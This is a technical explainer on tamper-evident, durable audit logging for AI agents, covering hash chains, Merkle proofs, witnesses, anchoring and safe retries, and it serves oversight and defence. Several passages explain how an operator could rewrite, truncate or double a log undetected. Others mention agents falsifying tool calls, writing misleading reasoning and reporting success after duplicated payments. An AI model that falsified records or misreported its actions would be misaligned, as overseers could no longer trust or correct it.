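Two records can expose a gap only if a reader can tell which entries describe the same action. That was the problem with the fourth email, and different fields would have solved it. Two drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet, propose what to record. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) sets out a complete log format. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) deals mainly with how agents prove who they are and obtain permission, but it includes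 a minimum list of fields for audit logs.

| Field | Why an investigator needs it | Sharif | Kasselman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's identity | Separates agents and people who share an account | Required | Required, with the user it acts for, if any |
| Model version | Shows whether an update preceded the fault | Optional | Not listed |
| Tool version | Shows how the tool handled its input that day | Optional | Not listed |
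| Arguments | Give the amount, recipient or file | Hash required | Not listed, only the action requested |
| Result | Shows whether the action took effect | Outcome and hash of the response required | Not listed |
| Authorisation | Shows who or what permitted the action | Mechanism optional | Decision required |
| Time | Puts events in order | Required | Required |
| Shared identifier | Links entries in different systems | Required within a session | Required |

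Neither list would be enough for the timber supplier. In Sharif's format, the payment record would contain a 64-character hash in place of the amount and the account number. Someone who still had the original request could confirm that it matched, but the supplier could not read either detail from the log alone. Sharif chose hashes to keep personal data out of the log, but they protect it only partly, because someone who knows the rest of the request can try different amounts until the hash matches.

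A log that meets Kasselman and colleagues' minimum could show that the agent asked to make a payment and that the server allowed it, but not who the recipient was. Zhao and colleagues criticise this gap and propose also recording the arguments that determine an action's effect. A separate IETF draft notes that the minimum also leaves the record's format to developers, so two firms could meet it with logs that no common tool can read.

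The identity draft is stronger on authorisation because it requires software to tie a confirmation in the agent's own interface to a grant from the authorisation server. In Zhao and colleagues' case, the agent emailed an attachment to a press address on 6 March after a confirmation in its chat window, but the server held no grant for it. The agent's log proves only that the interface registered a click under somebody's account. If the server's log is complete, this email contradicts the firm's claim about March. The clerk's approval in the invoice example has the same weakness, because the harness recorded it. A confirmation in the bank's own app would give the auditor a second record from outside the harness.

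The shared identifier works only if outside systems cooperate. For a payment, the simplest solution may be for the harness to copy the bank's payment reference into its result record. Kuehlewind and Birkholz propose a more general scheme in which the user's software, the agent and each service write their own records, and every request carries a common trace identifier from one system to the next. A web standard already passes such identifiers along, but they say it would need extending to carry identity, delegation and the current state of authorisation.

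### OpenTelemetry and the IETF drafts

OpenTelemetry's field names are a more practical starting point for many firms because existing monitoring products use them. They also cover some of what the IETF drafts leave out. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* recommend recording each response's identifier and the model that produced it. If an operator turns on the optional message history, the log also includes each tool call's full arguments, so it holds the actual account number rather than just a hash.

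The field names keep changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes to OpenTelemetry's AI conventions in every release from 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.37 renamed the field for the model's provider, 1.38 added details of tool calls, and 1.39 added conventions for the Model Context Protocol. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* tell makers of software built on version 1.36 or earlier not to change the version it uses by default. An investigator who searches two firms' logs for the newer field name could therefore miss every entry from the older software.

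None of these formats is a finished standard. According to Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, the AI conventions moved to their own repository in June 2026 and were still in development as of 21 August, with no official release there. An IETF working group had adopted the identity draft under a new name by September. Sharif's draft, an individual proposal, was due to expire on 29 September.

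The IETF drafts also differ in who writes the log. Sharif defines the audit trail as a hash chain of records that the agent produces, optionally signed with the agent's key. Zhao and colleagues' argument implies that such a trail can pass every check in the draft and still omit a payment. Kuehlewind and Birkholz come closer to solving this because, in their draft, the service that receives a request keeps its own record of it. They also allow the agent's host to run the recorder for convenience, but warn that the two could then collude. To address this, they suggest using an independent recorder or registering each record in an outside log, but only an independent recorder would catch an event that the host never recorded.

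### Recording the model's reasoning

A recorder outside the harness can also capture the model's written reasoning if the model's provider returns it. The record can then prove that the model produced certain words before it made a certain tool call, but not that the words are true. Dai and colleagues found that this distinction is easy to lose. When they gave AI readers the ledger along with the harness's record, most of what the readers cited from the ledger was the agent's own words, and adding the ledger did not make them better at naming the fault in the run.

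Suppose the reasoning before the timber payment reads, "The supplier confirmed the new account number by phone." The investigator shouldn't treat this as evidence that the call took place, but it is a reason to check the firm's phone records and to search the invoice for a sentence the model might have repeated. If the sentence is there, the invoice becomes the leading explanation for the payment. Without the reasoning, the investigator might have taken much longer to look there.

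An agent's written reasoning is stronger evidence when other records can confirm what it describes. If an agent writes that it will alter a log file, and the operating system then records the change, the change is unlikely to have been an accident. An innocent explanation carries less weight, especially if the agent expects someone to read it. The agents that falsified tool calls in the July attack could have written misleading reasoning for the same purpose. The absence of a stated plan also doesn't prove that an agent acted innocently.

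Reasoning is therefore worth keeping, despite the privacy risk. Sharif's format allows an operator to log only a hash of it. A hash would let an investigator confirm that a text the operator produces later is the original, but it would not help if the operator had deleted the text. A firm that wants to use the reasoning has to store the full text, perhaps apart from the main log and with fewer people allowed to read it.

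## How can a reader tell that a log has been altered?

A second recorder can expose an event that the harness left out, but whoever stores the two records can still change them later. To detect such changes, a reader recomputes the log's hashes and compares the result with a checkpoint that someone else keeps. Without that checkpoint, the hashes reveal only careless edits, because anyone who can rewrite the log can also recompute its hashes.

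### A chain of four records

Take four records from the payment of invoice 2217:

- *r*₁: the clerk tells the agent to pay the invoice
- *r*₂: the file tool returns the invoice, with the supplier's account number
- *r*₃: the clerk approves €4,820
- *r*₄: the payment tool returns "accepted" and a reference number

In a hash chain, each record gets a hash that covers both the record and the previous hash:

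*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *r*ᵢ)

The sign ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end, and *h*₀ is a fixed starting value, such as a row of zeros. So *h*₂ depends on the first two records and *h*₄ on all four. The log stores each hash beside its record.

Suppose someone later changes the account number in *r*₂. A reader checks each record by joining it to the stored hash before it, hashing the two together, and comparing the result with the stored hash beside the record. Which check fails depends on how much the editor changed:

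| What the editor changed | Record 1 | Record 2 | Record 3 | Record 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r*₂ only | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| *r*₂ and *h*₂ | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| *r*₂, *h*₂ and *h*₃ | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| *r*₂, *h*₂, *h*₃ and *h*₄ | passes | passes | passes | passes |

When the editor recomputes one record's hash, the check fails at the next record instead. Once the editor has recomputed the last hash, the log passes every check even though it contains a false account number.

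### What a chain alone cannot show

Recomputing a chain takes little time. The software described in *AuditWeave* (2026) chains about 44,600 events per second on one processor core, so an operator could rebuild a chain of a million records in under half a minute. Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, an article about an open-source recorder for agents, gives the example of a vendor that deletes the records of an embarrassing Tuesday and then recomputes the chain.

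Deleting records from the end is even easier because no later hash depends on them. If someone deletes *r*₄ and *h*₄, the other three records still pass every check. The log then appears to show that the clerk approved a payment but the agent never made it.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this weakness on their Agent Flight Recorder. They edited or deleted records at ten positions in a log of 10,000 artificial events. Checking the chain alone detected the change at nine positions but not at the last record, because their format stores each record's hash in the next record. The simulated attacker evidently did not recompute the later hashes, because then the check would have detected none of the changes.

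A checkpoint solves both problems. Suppose the firm sends its auditor the number 4 and the hash *h*₄ on the day of the payment. When the auditor later compares the log with this checkpoint, a shortened log will have too few records, and a recomputed one will end in a different hash. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that checks agents' permissions from a separate machine, depends on this comparison. Its software can find a gap in the record numbers or a mismatched hash by itself, but only a hash stored elsewhere will show that a privileged user has rewritten the whole table.

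A checkpoint protects only the records that existed when the firm sent it. If the firm sends one every hour, it has up to an hour to rewrite a new record undetected.

### Keys that change with every record

*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) describes a log for machines that can't contact an outsider every few minutes, such as an electronic wallet that only occasionally connects to a bank. The log is meant to stop an intruder who takes over the machine from forging the records already on it.

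Their method uses a message authentication code, a short tag computed from some data and a secret key. Nobody without the key can compute a valid tag. Leaving out the encryption that the full scheme also includes, it works like this:

1. The logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere share a starting key, *K*₁.
2. The logging machine writes record *i*, computes the chain hash *h*ᵢ, and adds a tag computed from *h*ᵢ with the key *K*ᵢ.
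3. It computes the next key, *K*ᵢ₊₁ = H(*K*ᵢ), and erases *K*ᵢ.
4. When the trusted machine receives the log, it computes all the keys from *K*₁ and checks the tags.

If an intruder takes over the machine just after the third record is written, the only key left on it is *K*₄. To change the account number in *r*₂, the intruder would need *K*₂ and *K*₃ to replace the tags, and nobody knows a practical way to recover them from *K*₄ by running the hash function backwards. Replacing *r*₃ with a different record would also require *K*₃, because the trusted machine uses that key to check the tag in that position.

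An intruder can still delete the end of the log and add nothing after it. Schneier and Kelsey therefore have the logging machine send a starting message to the trusted machine, and later write a closing record and erase the last key. A log without a closing record is suspicious, though a crash can also prevent the record from being written.

The scheme does not protect anything written after the takeover, since the intruder has the current key and all later ones. If the intruder arrives before the machine has erased the key for the latest record, that record is exposed too. Schneier and Kelsey also assume that erasure is permanent, so a backup or memory snapshot that preserved an old key would undo the protection. They point out that cryptography can reveal deletion but not prevent it, and can reveal it only if the machine eventually contacts the trusted machine.

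The main weakness of an AI agent's log is that anyone with the starting key, *K*₁, can compute every later key and forge the whole log. If the accounts department's employer runs both machines, the timber supplier gains no protection against forgery. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) quotes a message in which Kelsey noted a related limit, that such logs work only if the entries are true when the machine writes them. He considered a later version by Jason Holt, which uses digital signatures, far more practical.

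Schneier and Kelsey write that the problem disappears if the logging machine always has a fast, reliable connection to the trusted machine, because it can then send each record there immediately. Most agents already need a constant connection to reach their model, so evolving keys are probably most useful to them as a backup for when the connection fails.

### Merkle trees and short proofs

A hash chain is awkward for a reader who cares about one record. To connect *r*₂ to the final hash, the supplier would need every record after it, including other customers' payments. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. For the same four records, the software computes:

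- the hash of each record: *a*₁, *a*₂, *a*₃ and *a*₄
- the hash of each pair: *b*₁ = H(*a*₁ ‖ *a*₂) and *b*₂ = H(*a*₃ ‖ *a*₄)
- the root: *R*₄ = H(*b*₁ ‖ *b*₂)

Changing any record changes every hash above it, including the root, as transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains with a similar tree. The root therefore serves the same purpose as the last hash in a chain, and the firm can put it in a checkpoint.

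An inclusion proof shows that a record belongs to the tree. For *r*₂, the firm gives the supplier the record and two hashes, *a*₁ and *b*₂, but no other record. The supplier computes *a*₂ from the record, then *b*₁ from *a*₁ and *a*₂, then the root from *b*₁ and *b*₂. If the result equals the root in a checkpoint that the supplier trusts, the record was in the log at that checkpoint.

Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. For a log of 2²⁰ records, just over a million, the proof contains 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

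A consistency proof shows that a newer log still contains everything in an older one, unchanged and in the same order. Suppose the supplier saved *R*₄ yesterday and the log now has eight records. The new root is *R*₈ = H(*R*₄ ‖ *b*), where *b* is the hash summarising records five to eight. The firm sends *b*, and the supplier checks that it combines with the saved *R*₄ to give *R*₈. If somebody has since changed *r*₂, the firm would have to break the hash function to find a false *b* that passes this check. Other log sizes need more hashes, but the proof grows only slowly with the log.

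Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, built a log of this type and measured it on 80 million system events. Proving that a randomly chosen event was in the log took 3 KB of data, while a hash chain might have needed 800 MB. The prototype added 1,750 events per second on a single processor core, or 10,500 if other hardware computed the signatures. It handled more than 8,000 audits per second, according to their slides.

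Short proofs can still be slow to produce. For a log of 10,000 actions, Zhang's PunkGo produces a proof of the expected 14 hashes, or 448 bytes, but takes about 19 milliseconds because it loads every stored hash first. A test with 100,000 actions became impractical. Zhang plans to fix this fault in the implementation. Crosby and Wallach's results show that a tree can handle far larger logs.

Somebody also has to receive the proofs and check them. Crosby and Wallach warn that an operator can tamper with the records behind a checkpoint if it knows nobody will examine that checkpoint. At least one auditor therefore has to examine each checkpoint, though no auditor has to examine them all. Google, which developed the Trillian software for such logs, similarly separates lightweight checks that every reader can make from full audits, for which a few dedicated auditors download all the data.

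### Deleting records without breaking the log

An operator may have a good reason to delete part of a log, such as a customer's personal data. If the chain or tree covers only a hash of the text, the operator can delete the text and keep the hash, and all the other checks still work. *aiAuthZ* does this with old records. It clears the encrypted text, marks the record as redacted, and adds an entry about the redaction to the chain. A reader can then tell an announced deletion from a hidden one, but can't judge whether the deleted text mattered.

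Crosby and Wallach's tree lets an operator remove whole events under an agreed rule, such as all events of a certain type, and prove that it removed nothing else.

### The precedent of Certificate Transparency

The best-known use of these proofs is on the web. When a browser connects to a bank's website, it relies on a certificate, a signed statement that links the site's name to a public key. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates. An authority that makes a mistake or is hacked can issue a certificate that lets somebody else pose as the bank.

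Under Certificate Transparency, which the IETF specified in 2013, public logs list the certificates that authorities issue. A bank can search the logs for certificates in its name that it never requested. The logs use Merkle trees, so browsers and auditors can check that a certificate is in a log and that no earlier entry has been changed or removed, without trusting the company that runs the log. Zhang notes that the system now protects billions of certificates.

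Public certificate logs show that the mathematics works at a scale far beyond any single firm's agents, but they are a weaker precedent for spotting false entries. Anyone can read a certificate log and recognise a false entry. An agent's records contain invoices and emails, so the firm would publish only checkpoints and show the records to a few people, who would have fewer chances to notice that something was wrong.

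### Two versions of one log

An operator can also keep two versions of a log. Suppose the firm shows its auditor a log with the account number it really used and shows the supplier another with the correct number. Both contain 1,000 records, and the firm has signed a checkpoint for each. Every inclusion and consistency proof works within its own version, so neither the auditor nor the supplier can find anything wrong on its own.

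If the auditor and the supplier compare checkpoints, they will find two different roots for the same 1,000 records, both signed by the firm. That is strong evidence of misconduct, because an honest log has only one root at each size. If one version has grown to 1,200 records, they can ask the firm for a consistency proof between the two checkpoints, and the firm will not be able to produce one.

Readers of a private log may never meet, so somebody else has to compare their checkpoints in case the log's operator has given them different versions. Crosby and Wallach propose that anyone who receives a checkpoint pass it to several auditors at once. The specification for Certificate Transparency recognised the danger but left the method of exchange to later work. Schneier and Kelsey had suggested an early version in 1998, in which machines regularly write one another's latest chain hash into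 their own logs. If a machine's earlier entries were then changed, its log would no longer match the hashes held by the others.

A more organised approach uses witnesses, parties outside the operator's control that sign checkpoints. Each witness keeps a record of the last checkpoint it signed. When the operator submits a new one, the witness asks for a consistency proof between the two and signs only if the proof is valid. Readers accept a checkpoint only if enough witnesses have signed it.

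For example, readers might require signatures from four of five witnesses. Two conflicting checkpoints would then need eight signatures, so at least three of the five witnesses would have to sign both, which an honest witness never does. The firm would have to corrupt three witnesses to deceive its readers. The log could still run with one witness offline. With *n* witnesses and *k* required signatures, the firm has to corrupt at least 2*k* − *n*.

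This arithmetic assumes that the witnesses are independent of the firm and of one another. Help Net Security notes that a witness run by a vendor proves nothing to that vendor's customers.

A witness receives only a record count, some hashes and the firm's signature, so it learns nothing about the invoices and can't tell whether the records are true. Zhao and colleagues proved that no checkpoint can reveal an event the firm never recorded.

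### Witnesses, timestamps and blockchains

An operator can place a checkpoint beyond its own reach in two other ways. It can send a hash to a timestamping authority, a service that adds the time and signs both. It can also "anchor" the log by writing its root to a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together.

| | Witnesses | Trusted timestamp | Blockchain anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
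| What it shows | Readers have the same log, and it has only grown | The hash existed by a certain time | The root existed by a certain time, and everyone can see it |
| Whom or what readers trust | Enough witnesses not to collude | The timestamping authority | The blockchain, and a known account for the operator |
| Delay | A request and reply for each witness | One request and reply | Until the network has settled the transaction |
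| Cost | Somebody has to run the witnesses | Low | A fee for each anchor |

A timestamp helps detect backdating. If the supplier complains on 9 March and the firm produces a record of careful checks from 2 March, a timestamp from 2 March shows that the firm did not invent the record after the complaint. A timestamp alone does not reveal double logs, because the firm can have both versions timestamped and show each reader only one.

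In *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, a proposal without measurements, Brömme (2026) cautions that a blockchain anchor shows only the latest time the hash could have been created. The action may have happened much earlier. When several agents anchor records separately, the order of the records on the blockchain may reflect fees or network delays instead of the order of the actions.

Anchoring fees depend mainly on the network and how often the operator anchors. Bindschaedler and colleagues ran 100 anchoring transactions on a test network and projected the cost for 100,000 events. They assumed one event per second and a price of $2,500 for ether, the currency used to pay the fees. In the table, "Ethereum" means the main Ethereum network. The cheaper option is a secondary network that processes transactions in bulk and settles them on the main one.

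| Events per anchor | Time between anchors | Ethereum | Secondary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

An attacker who takes over the machine can still rewrite recent records undetected until the next anchor, so the time between anchors is roughly the loss window. Even a ten-second window is affordable on the secondary network, though actual fees vary and settlement delays would lengthen the window.

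### What the 2026 systems cost to run

Several groups have built tamper-evident logs for agents. Their papers are preprints, so independent experts may not have reviewed them, and most of the tests used artificial events.

| System | Measured cost | What the tests recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Flight Recorder | 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event | Artificial events, plus 38 from earlier runs of a real agent |
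| PunkGo | 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds per action | Scripted actions |
| AuditWeave | About 22 microseconds per event | A set of benchmark events |
| NovaFabric | 76 KB per run; slowdown too small to measure | 100 runs of real agents |

The speeds are not directly comparable. PunkGo's time is mostly spent writing to disk, for example, while *AuditWeave* compares its chain with adding items to a list in memory, and finds that the chain takes 93 times as long. At these speeds, hashing would still be a tiny part of an agent's running time, because a step that calls a model or searches a database typically takes tens or hundreds of milliseconds.

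The Agent Flight Recorder collects events into batches of 100 by default and builds a Merkle tree over each batch. It chains the batches by hashing each tree's root, *M*ₜ, with the previous chain value: *R*ₜ = H(*M*ₜ ‖ *R*ₜ₋₁). It then anchors *R*ₜ. A missing batch therefore breaks the chain. The recorder stores the full text of each event separately and can encrypt it, so an operator can give an auditor the key to a single event.

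Bindschaedler and colleagues' full system took 48 microseconds per event in total. Their plain log without any protection took 20, so the full system added about 27, though they write that it "adds" 48. For every hundredth event, preparing the anchor took around 30 milliseconds, which a finished product could do in the background. In a speed test that replayed 38 recorded events from five SWE-agent runs, with no agent running, the full system added about 14 microseconds.

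They also made the recorder produce two conflicting histories, starting from ten different positions. Comparison with the anchored roots revealed all ten conflicts, none of which showed up in the hash chain or the Merkle trees.

*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) combines more of the methods. The system packs all the records of a run into one file, signs it, obtains a trusted timestamp and enters it in a Merkle log. Witnesses sign the log's checkpoints. In the tests, real agents running on a small open-weight model decided whether a piece of software was ready for release. The median run was 1.8% faster with recording than without, so the time that recording added was smaller than the ordinary variation in the model's speed.

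The software detected all three types of tampering that Seyedkazemi Ardebili tried: changing a field, removing the seal and altering the timestamp. None of the paper's eight research questions concerns the witnesses, so the paper offers no evidence about how well they work or how much they delay a checkpoint. No outside party has tried to verify one of the files. An early build lost every record of network calls, file changes and human approvals without reporting an error.

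Seyedkazemi Ardebili read the official documentation of eleven widely used tools for tracing agents in June 2026 and found no cryptographic protection against later changes in any of them. Amazon's CloudTrail, which logs activity in Amazon's cloud service, offers some protection by signing hashes of its log files. But it records calls to cloud services, not the text of an agent's run, and readers have to trust Amazon.

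### Does a blockchain add anything to witnesses?

Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that anchoring is the only method they considered that doesn't require the parties to agree beforehand on whose infrastructure to trust. This could help two firms that end up in a dispute after their agents deal with each other once. A blockchain may also outlast a witness service.

This advantage is limited because readers still need to know which account and which contract (the small program that stores the roots) belong to the operator. If the firm can use a second account that the supplier doesn't know about, it can anchor a second history there. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that operators publish these details in a signed statement, but then readers have to make sure they all received the same one. Somebody also has to notice if the firm delays its anchors. And the blockchain holds only a 32-byte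 root, so a supplier can't use it to recover records that the firm has lost or withheld.

A blockchain therefore seems to add little for a firm whose customers and auditor can agree on a few independent witnesses. Bindschaedler and colleagues concede that a transparency log or a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler when the parties have already agreed on an auditor, and they did not test either against their own system. A firm that expects disputes with strangers could use witnesses for every checkpoint and also anchor one checkpoint a day on a blockchain. At the projected fees, the daily anchoring would cost less than a dollar a year on the secondary network, or about $2,500 a year on Ethereum.

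## How does a log survive when the software or machine fails?

A checkpoint can show that a record is missing but cannot restore it. A record survives a failure only if a copy has already reached a place the failure does not affect. Getting it there takes several steps, and a program that writes to a file normally receives a success message long before the last step.

### From memory to another machine

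When the bank accepts the payment for invoice 2217, the harness first holds the result in memory, then writes it to the log file. This write usually only copies the record into a buffer, an area of memory that the operating system empties to disk later. The harness can request a flush to move the buffered data to disk immediately. According to the Linux manual page *fsync(2)*, the flush command makes the program wait until the disk reports that the transfer has finished. Finally, the harness can send a copy to another machine.

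| Furthest place the record has reached | Harness crashes | Power fails | Disk breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness's memory | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Operating system's buffer | Survives | Lost | Lost |
| Local disk | Survives | Survives | Lost |
| Another machine's disk | Survives | Survives | Survives |

In *LogAct*, Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues (2026) built an agent log with three kinds of storage that roughly match these rows. The first version keeps its records in memory and offers no durability. The second keeps them in a local database, which survives a restart but not the permanent loss of the machine. The third keeps them in a remote store.

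Flushing a log file may not be enough to save its entries. If the file is new, the harness also has to flush the directory that lists it, or the directory may not list the file after a crash. Some drives also have their own cache, and according to Tantor Labs' *Reliability and the Write-Ahead Log*, a hosted copy of a database manual, many solid-state drives by default ignore the instruction to empty it.

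A flush can also fail outright. Rebello, Patel and colleagues tested three Linux file systems in *Can Applications Recover from fsync Failures?* (2020) and found that all three mark the data as saved after a failed flush. A second attempt may therefore report success without writing anything. The PostgreSQL wiki's *Fsync Errors* lists several databases that changed how they handle such errors. A recorder's safest course is probably to treat the records as lost and write them again elsewhere while it still has them in memory.

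### Half-written records and restarts

Disks write data in sectors, commonly of 512 bytes, so if power fails during a write, a record that spans several sectors may be only partly saved. The log could then end halfway through the supplier's account number.

To detect this, the recorder stores each record's length and a checksum, a short number computed from the contents. After a restart, it reads the log from the beginning and recomputes each checksum until one fails to match. In a hash-chained log, the record's hash can serve as the checksum.

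*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) lists two ways to deal with a record that a crash left incomplete. The software can cut the log back to the last complete record, or leave the fragment in place and skip it when reading. Leaving it seems better for evidence, because an outsider can then see where the crash happened.

A crash can also look like tampering. Suppose the harness sends the auditor a checkpoint for 1,000 records when only 990 have reached the disk, and then the power fails. After the restart the log has 990 records, just as if somebody had deleted the last ten. The harness should therefore flush the records to disk before it sends the checkpoint.

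Even widely used software has contained mistakes of this kind. *All file systems are not created equal* (2015) summarises a study that examined eleven applications with a tool for finding crash faults. The study found 60 weaknesses. Twelve could lose data that should have been safe, and five caused failures without any error message.

### The loss window

The loss window is the time between an event and the moment its record is safe from a particular failure. For a power cut, it depends mainly on how often the recorder flushes:

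records at risk = records per second × seconds between flushes

If an agent produces 50 records a second and flushes them to disk every 200 milliseconds, a power cut could destroy up to roughly 10 records (50 × 0.2), or about five on average. If the recorder also sends copies to another machine once a minute, a broken disk could destroy up to a minute's worth, which is 3,000 records.

In the database PostgreSQL, if a program does not wait for the flush, the delay can reach three times the chosen interval, according to its manual. With the default settings, that is 600 milliseconds, according to a guide hosted by O'Reilly, so the same agent could lose 30 records. An overloaded machine might take even longer.

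Shorter intervals mean more flushes, and how long each flush takes depends on the drive. *High-Performance DBMSs with io_uring* (2025) reports that durable writes take milliseconds on consumer drives and microseconds on enterprise drives, which have enough reserve power to save their cache after a power cut. The table below assumes 5 milliseconds per flush for a consumer drive and 50 microseconds for an enterprise drive.

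| Time between flushes | Records at risk | Time spent flushing, consumer drive | Time spent flushing, enterprise drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 50 | 0.5% | 0.005% |
| 200 milliseconds | 10 | 2.5% | 0.025% |
| 20 milliseconds | 1 | 25% | 0.25% |

A few flushes take much longer than average. *Barrier Enabled IO Stack for Flash Storage* (2017) reports that on two types of device, about one flush in 10,000 took at least 30 times as long as the average. At 50 flushes a second, a wait that long would occur about every three minutes.

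The amount of data written also affects speed. *Fast Failure Recovery for Main-Memory DBMSs on Multicores* (2016) compared ways of logging database transactions on a single solid-state drive. With a detailed method, the average transaction took 38 milliseconds with flushing and 10 without. With a method that wrote about a tenth as much data, it took 14 with flushing and 7 without.

Several records can share a flush, which reduces the number of flushes but makes the first record wait for the others. *Weakly Durable High-Performance Transactions* (2021) found that this wait grew as the system handled more transactions per second. The delay added by flushing can still be small. *Multimmit* (2026) describes a system where many machines agree on the order of transactions and adjacent records may share a flush. At 500,000 transactions per second, flushing raised the median delay from 60 to 68 milliseconds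 within North America and from 389 to 397 milliseconds worldwide.

Most agents produce far less data. In a 30-second programming task, Balakrishnan and colleagues' agent wrote about 80 KB of log, of which 70 KB was its fixed instructions. Running the model took most of the time, even when the log was in a remote store. An operator can therefore flush before every payment or deletion without adding much delay, and flush routine records, such as file reads, in batches.

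### Recording an action before taking it

Frequent flushing alone does not guarantee that a payment has a record. The harness might send the payment and crash before writing anything about it. Databases solve a similar problem with write-ahead logging, in which the software describes a change in the log before making it. For invoice 2217, the steps would be:

1. The harness writes an intention, a record of the payment it is about to request, with the amount, the account number and the approval.
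2. It waits until this record is durable, meaning safe from the failures the operator has chosen to guard against.
3. It sends the request to the bank.
4. It writes the outcome and makes that record durable before passing the result to the model.

A crash can interrupt the sequence at five points:

| When the harness crashes | What the log contains | Has the bank paid? |
|---|---|---|
| Before the intention is durable | Nothing, or a fragment | No |
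| After that, but before the request leaves | Intention only | No |
| After the request leaves, but before a reply | Intention only | Perhaps, or it may pay later |
| After the reply, but before the outcome is durable | Intention only | Yes, if the reply confirmed it |
| After the outcome is durable | Intention and outcome | As the outcome states |

The three cases in the middle leave identical logs, so after a restart the harness has to check with the bank whether the payment went through. If it always treated the payment as failed, it would sometimes pay twice, and if it always treated it as successful, it would sometimes leave the supplier unpaid. *L3M* (2026), an agent system that stores every record before the corresponding action leaves the program, has the same limit. If it crashes between an action and the record of its result, it may have to reconcile the call with the outside service.

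Joshi tested this on Crewroom, Joshi's own private harness. In three runs, a tool started a 30-second command and Joshi killed the harness after four seconds. Each time, the log contained the intention to run the command, and after the restart the harness sent the model a message that the outcome was unknown and that it should check before repeating the command. The test did not cover power cuts, because Crewroom hands records to the operating system without forcing them to the disk. After a crash, Crewroom also labels a call as unknown even if it never started. This is cautious, but it can lead an investigator to look for an action that did not happen.

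An agent doesn't need to repeat steps whose outcomes are recorded. When *AgentRewind* (2026) restarts an agent from an earlier point, it returns the stored results of the steps before that point without running their tools again. A harness that restarted the invoice task from the beginning without using stored results could pay a supplier twice.

### Why asking the bank may not be enough

A test in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) shows why an agent should check its past actions before retrying after an error. A user asked an agent to send $200 to each of eight coworkers. The first payment went through, but the payment service returned an error. In one run, the agent looked at its past payments, found the first $200 and paid only the other seven people. In another, it sent the first payment again before checking. The extra $200 emptied the balance, so the agent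 charged the last coworker's payment to the user's card. The test's ordinary scoring did not detect the problem because it checked only who had received money and that each payment was $200.

Checking whether an action has happened before retrying it doesn't prevent a repeat if the first request is still on its way. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, ran 25,930 tests in which agents used simulated services such as billing and email, often with a fault in one request. When an action had succeeded but the reply was lost, the six strongest models repeated it in 0.5% of runs. When the request had timed out but took effect later, they repeated it in 56% of runs, usually after checking and finding nothing.

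Li proves that better checking cannot remove this problem. Suppose the bank shows no payment. Either the request was lost, or it will arrive later. Until it arrives, every check gives the same answer in both cases. A policy that eventually resends a lost request will therefore also resend a delayed one if the delay is long enough, and the supplier will receive the money twice.

Waiting solves the problem if the bank guarantees a maximum delay, but otherwise helps only partly. In one set of tests, requests took between 40 seconds and two hours to take effect. Even when the software assumed a one-hour maximum delay before checking and retrying, the agents completed the task without duplicates in only 84% of runs.

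The conservative response to a call with an unknown outcome is to stop and ask a person. *Call-Level Revision Contracts for LLM-Authored Workflows* (2026) describes software that by default refuses to repeat such a call. An operator can order a retry, which the software records. Retries can create at most one duplicate for each call that was in progress at the time of the crash.

### How an identifier prevents a second payment

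A unique action identifier, which programmers call an idempotency key, makes a retry safe if the receiving system supports it. The harness creates one for the payment of invoice 2217, stores it in the intention record and sends it with the request. The bank saves the identifier and the payment in a single database transaction, so either both are saved or neither is. If the same identifier arrives again, the bank returns the original result without moving more money. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) uses this design. A program that missed the reply can also use the identifier to look up the outcome.

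In Li's tests, duplicates fell from 28% of runs to 4% when agents could attach an identifier to every action. The remaining duplicates came from agents that omitted the identifier on the first attempt or changed it for the retry. When agents retried delayed requests with the original identifier, none of the 432 retries caused a duplicate. It therefore seems safer for the harness to assign the identifier than to rely on the model to do it.

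*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes an identifier by hashing the agent's name, the type of action, its contents and a rounded time. If the software recomputed this identifier with the current time, a retry in the next time period would get a new one. Two genuine payments of the same amount to the same account within one period could also get the same identifier, and the bank would ignore the second. A random identifier that the harness stores before acting avoids both errors.

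Identifiers also expire. *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files* (2026) looks for payment systems in which a retry can happen after the provider has discarded the identifier. If the bank keeps identifiers for 24 hours and the firm's machine is down for two days, an automatic retry could pay the supplier again. The harness should compare the intention's age with the bank's limit before retrying.

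*A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) found that one protocol, ACP, requires an identifier in its ordinary web interface but not in its interface for the Model Context Protocol. An agent using the latter could therefore submit a valid purchase that has no protection against repetition.

Duplicated actions are another reason to preserve the bank's own record. In 90% of Li's runs with a duplicated action, the agent reported that it had completed the task. An investigator who read only that report would have no reason to suspect a second payment.

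### Copies that fail separately

A copy on another machine helps only if the same fault cannot disable both machines. A failure domain is a set of components that one fault can disable together. For example, a failed power supply can disable two disks in the same server, and a fire can disable two servers in the same building.

Operators often want the log to keep accepting records after some machines crash. Common methods for surviving *f* crashes use 2*f* + 1 machines and count a record as saved once a majority, *f* + 1, have stored it. Surviving one crash this way takes three machines, two of which must store a record before it counts as saved.

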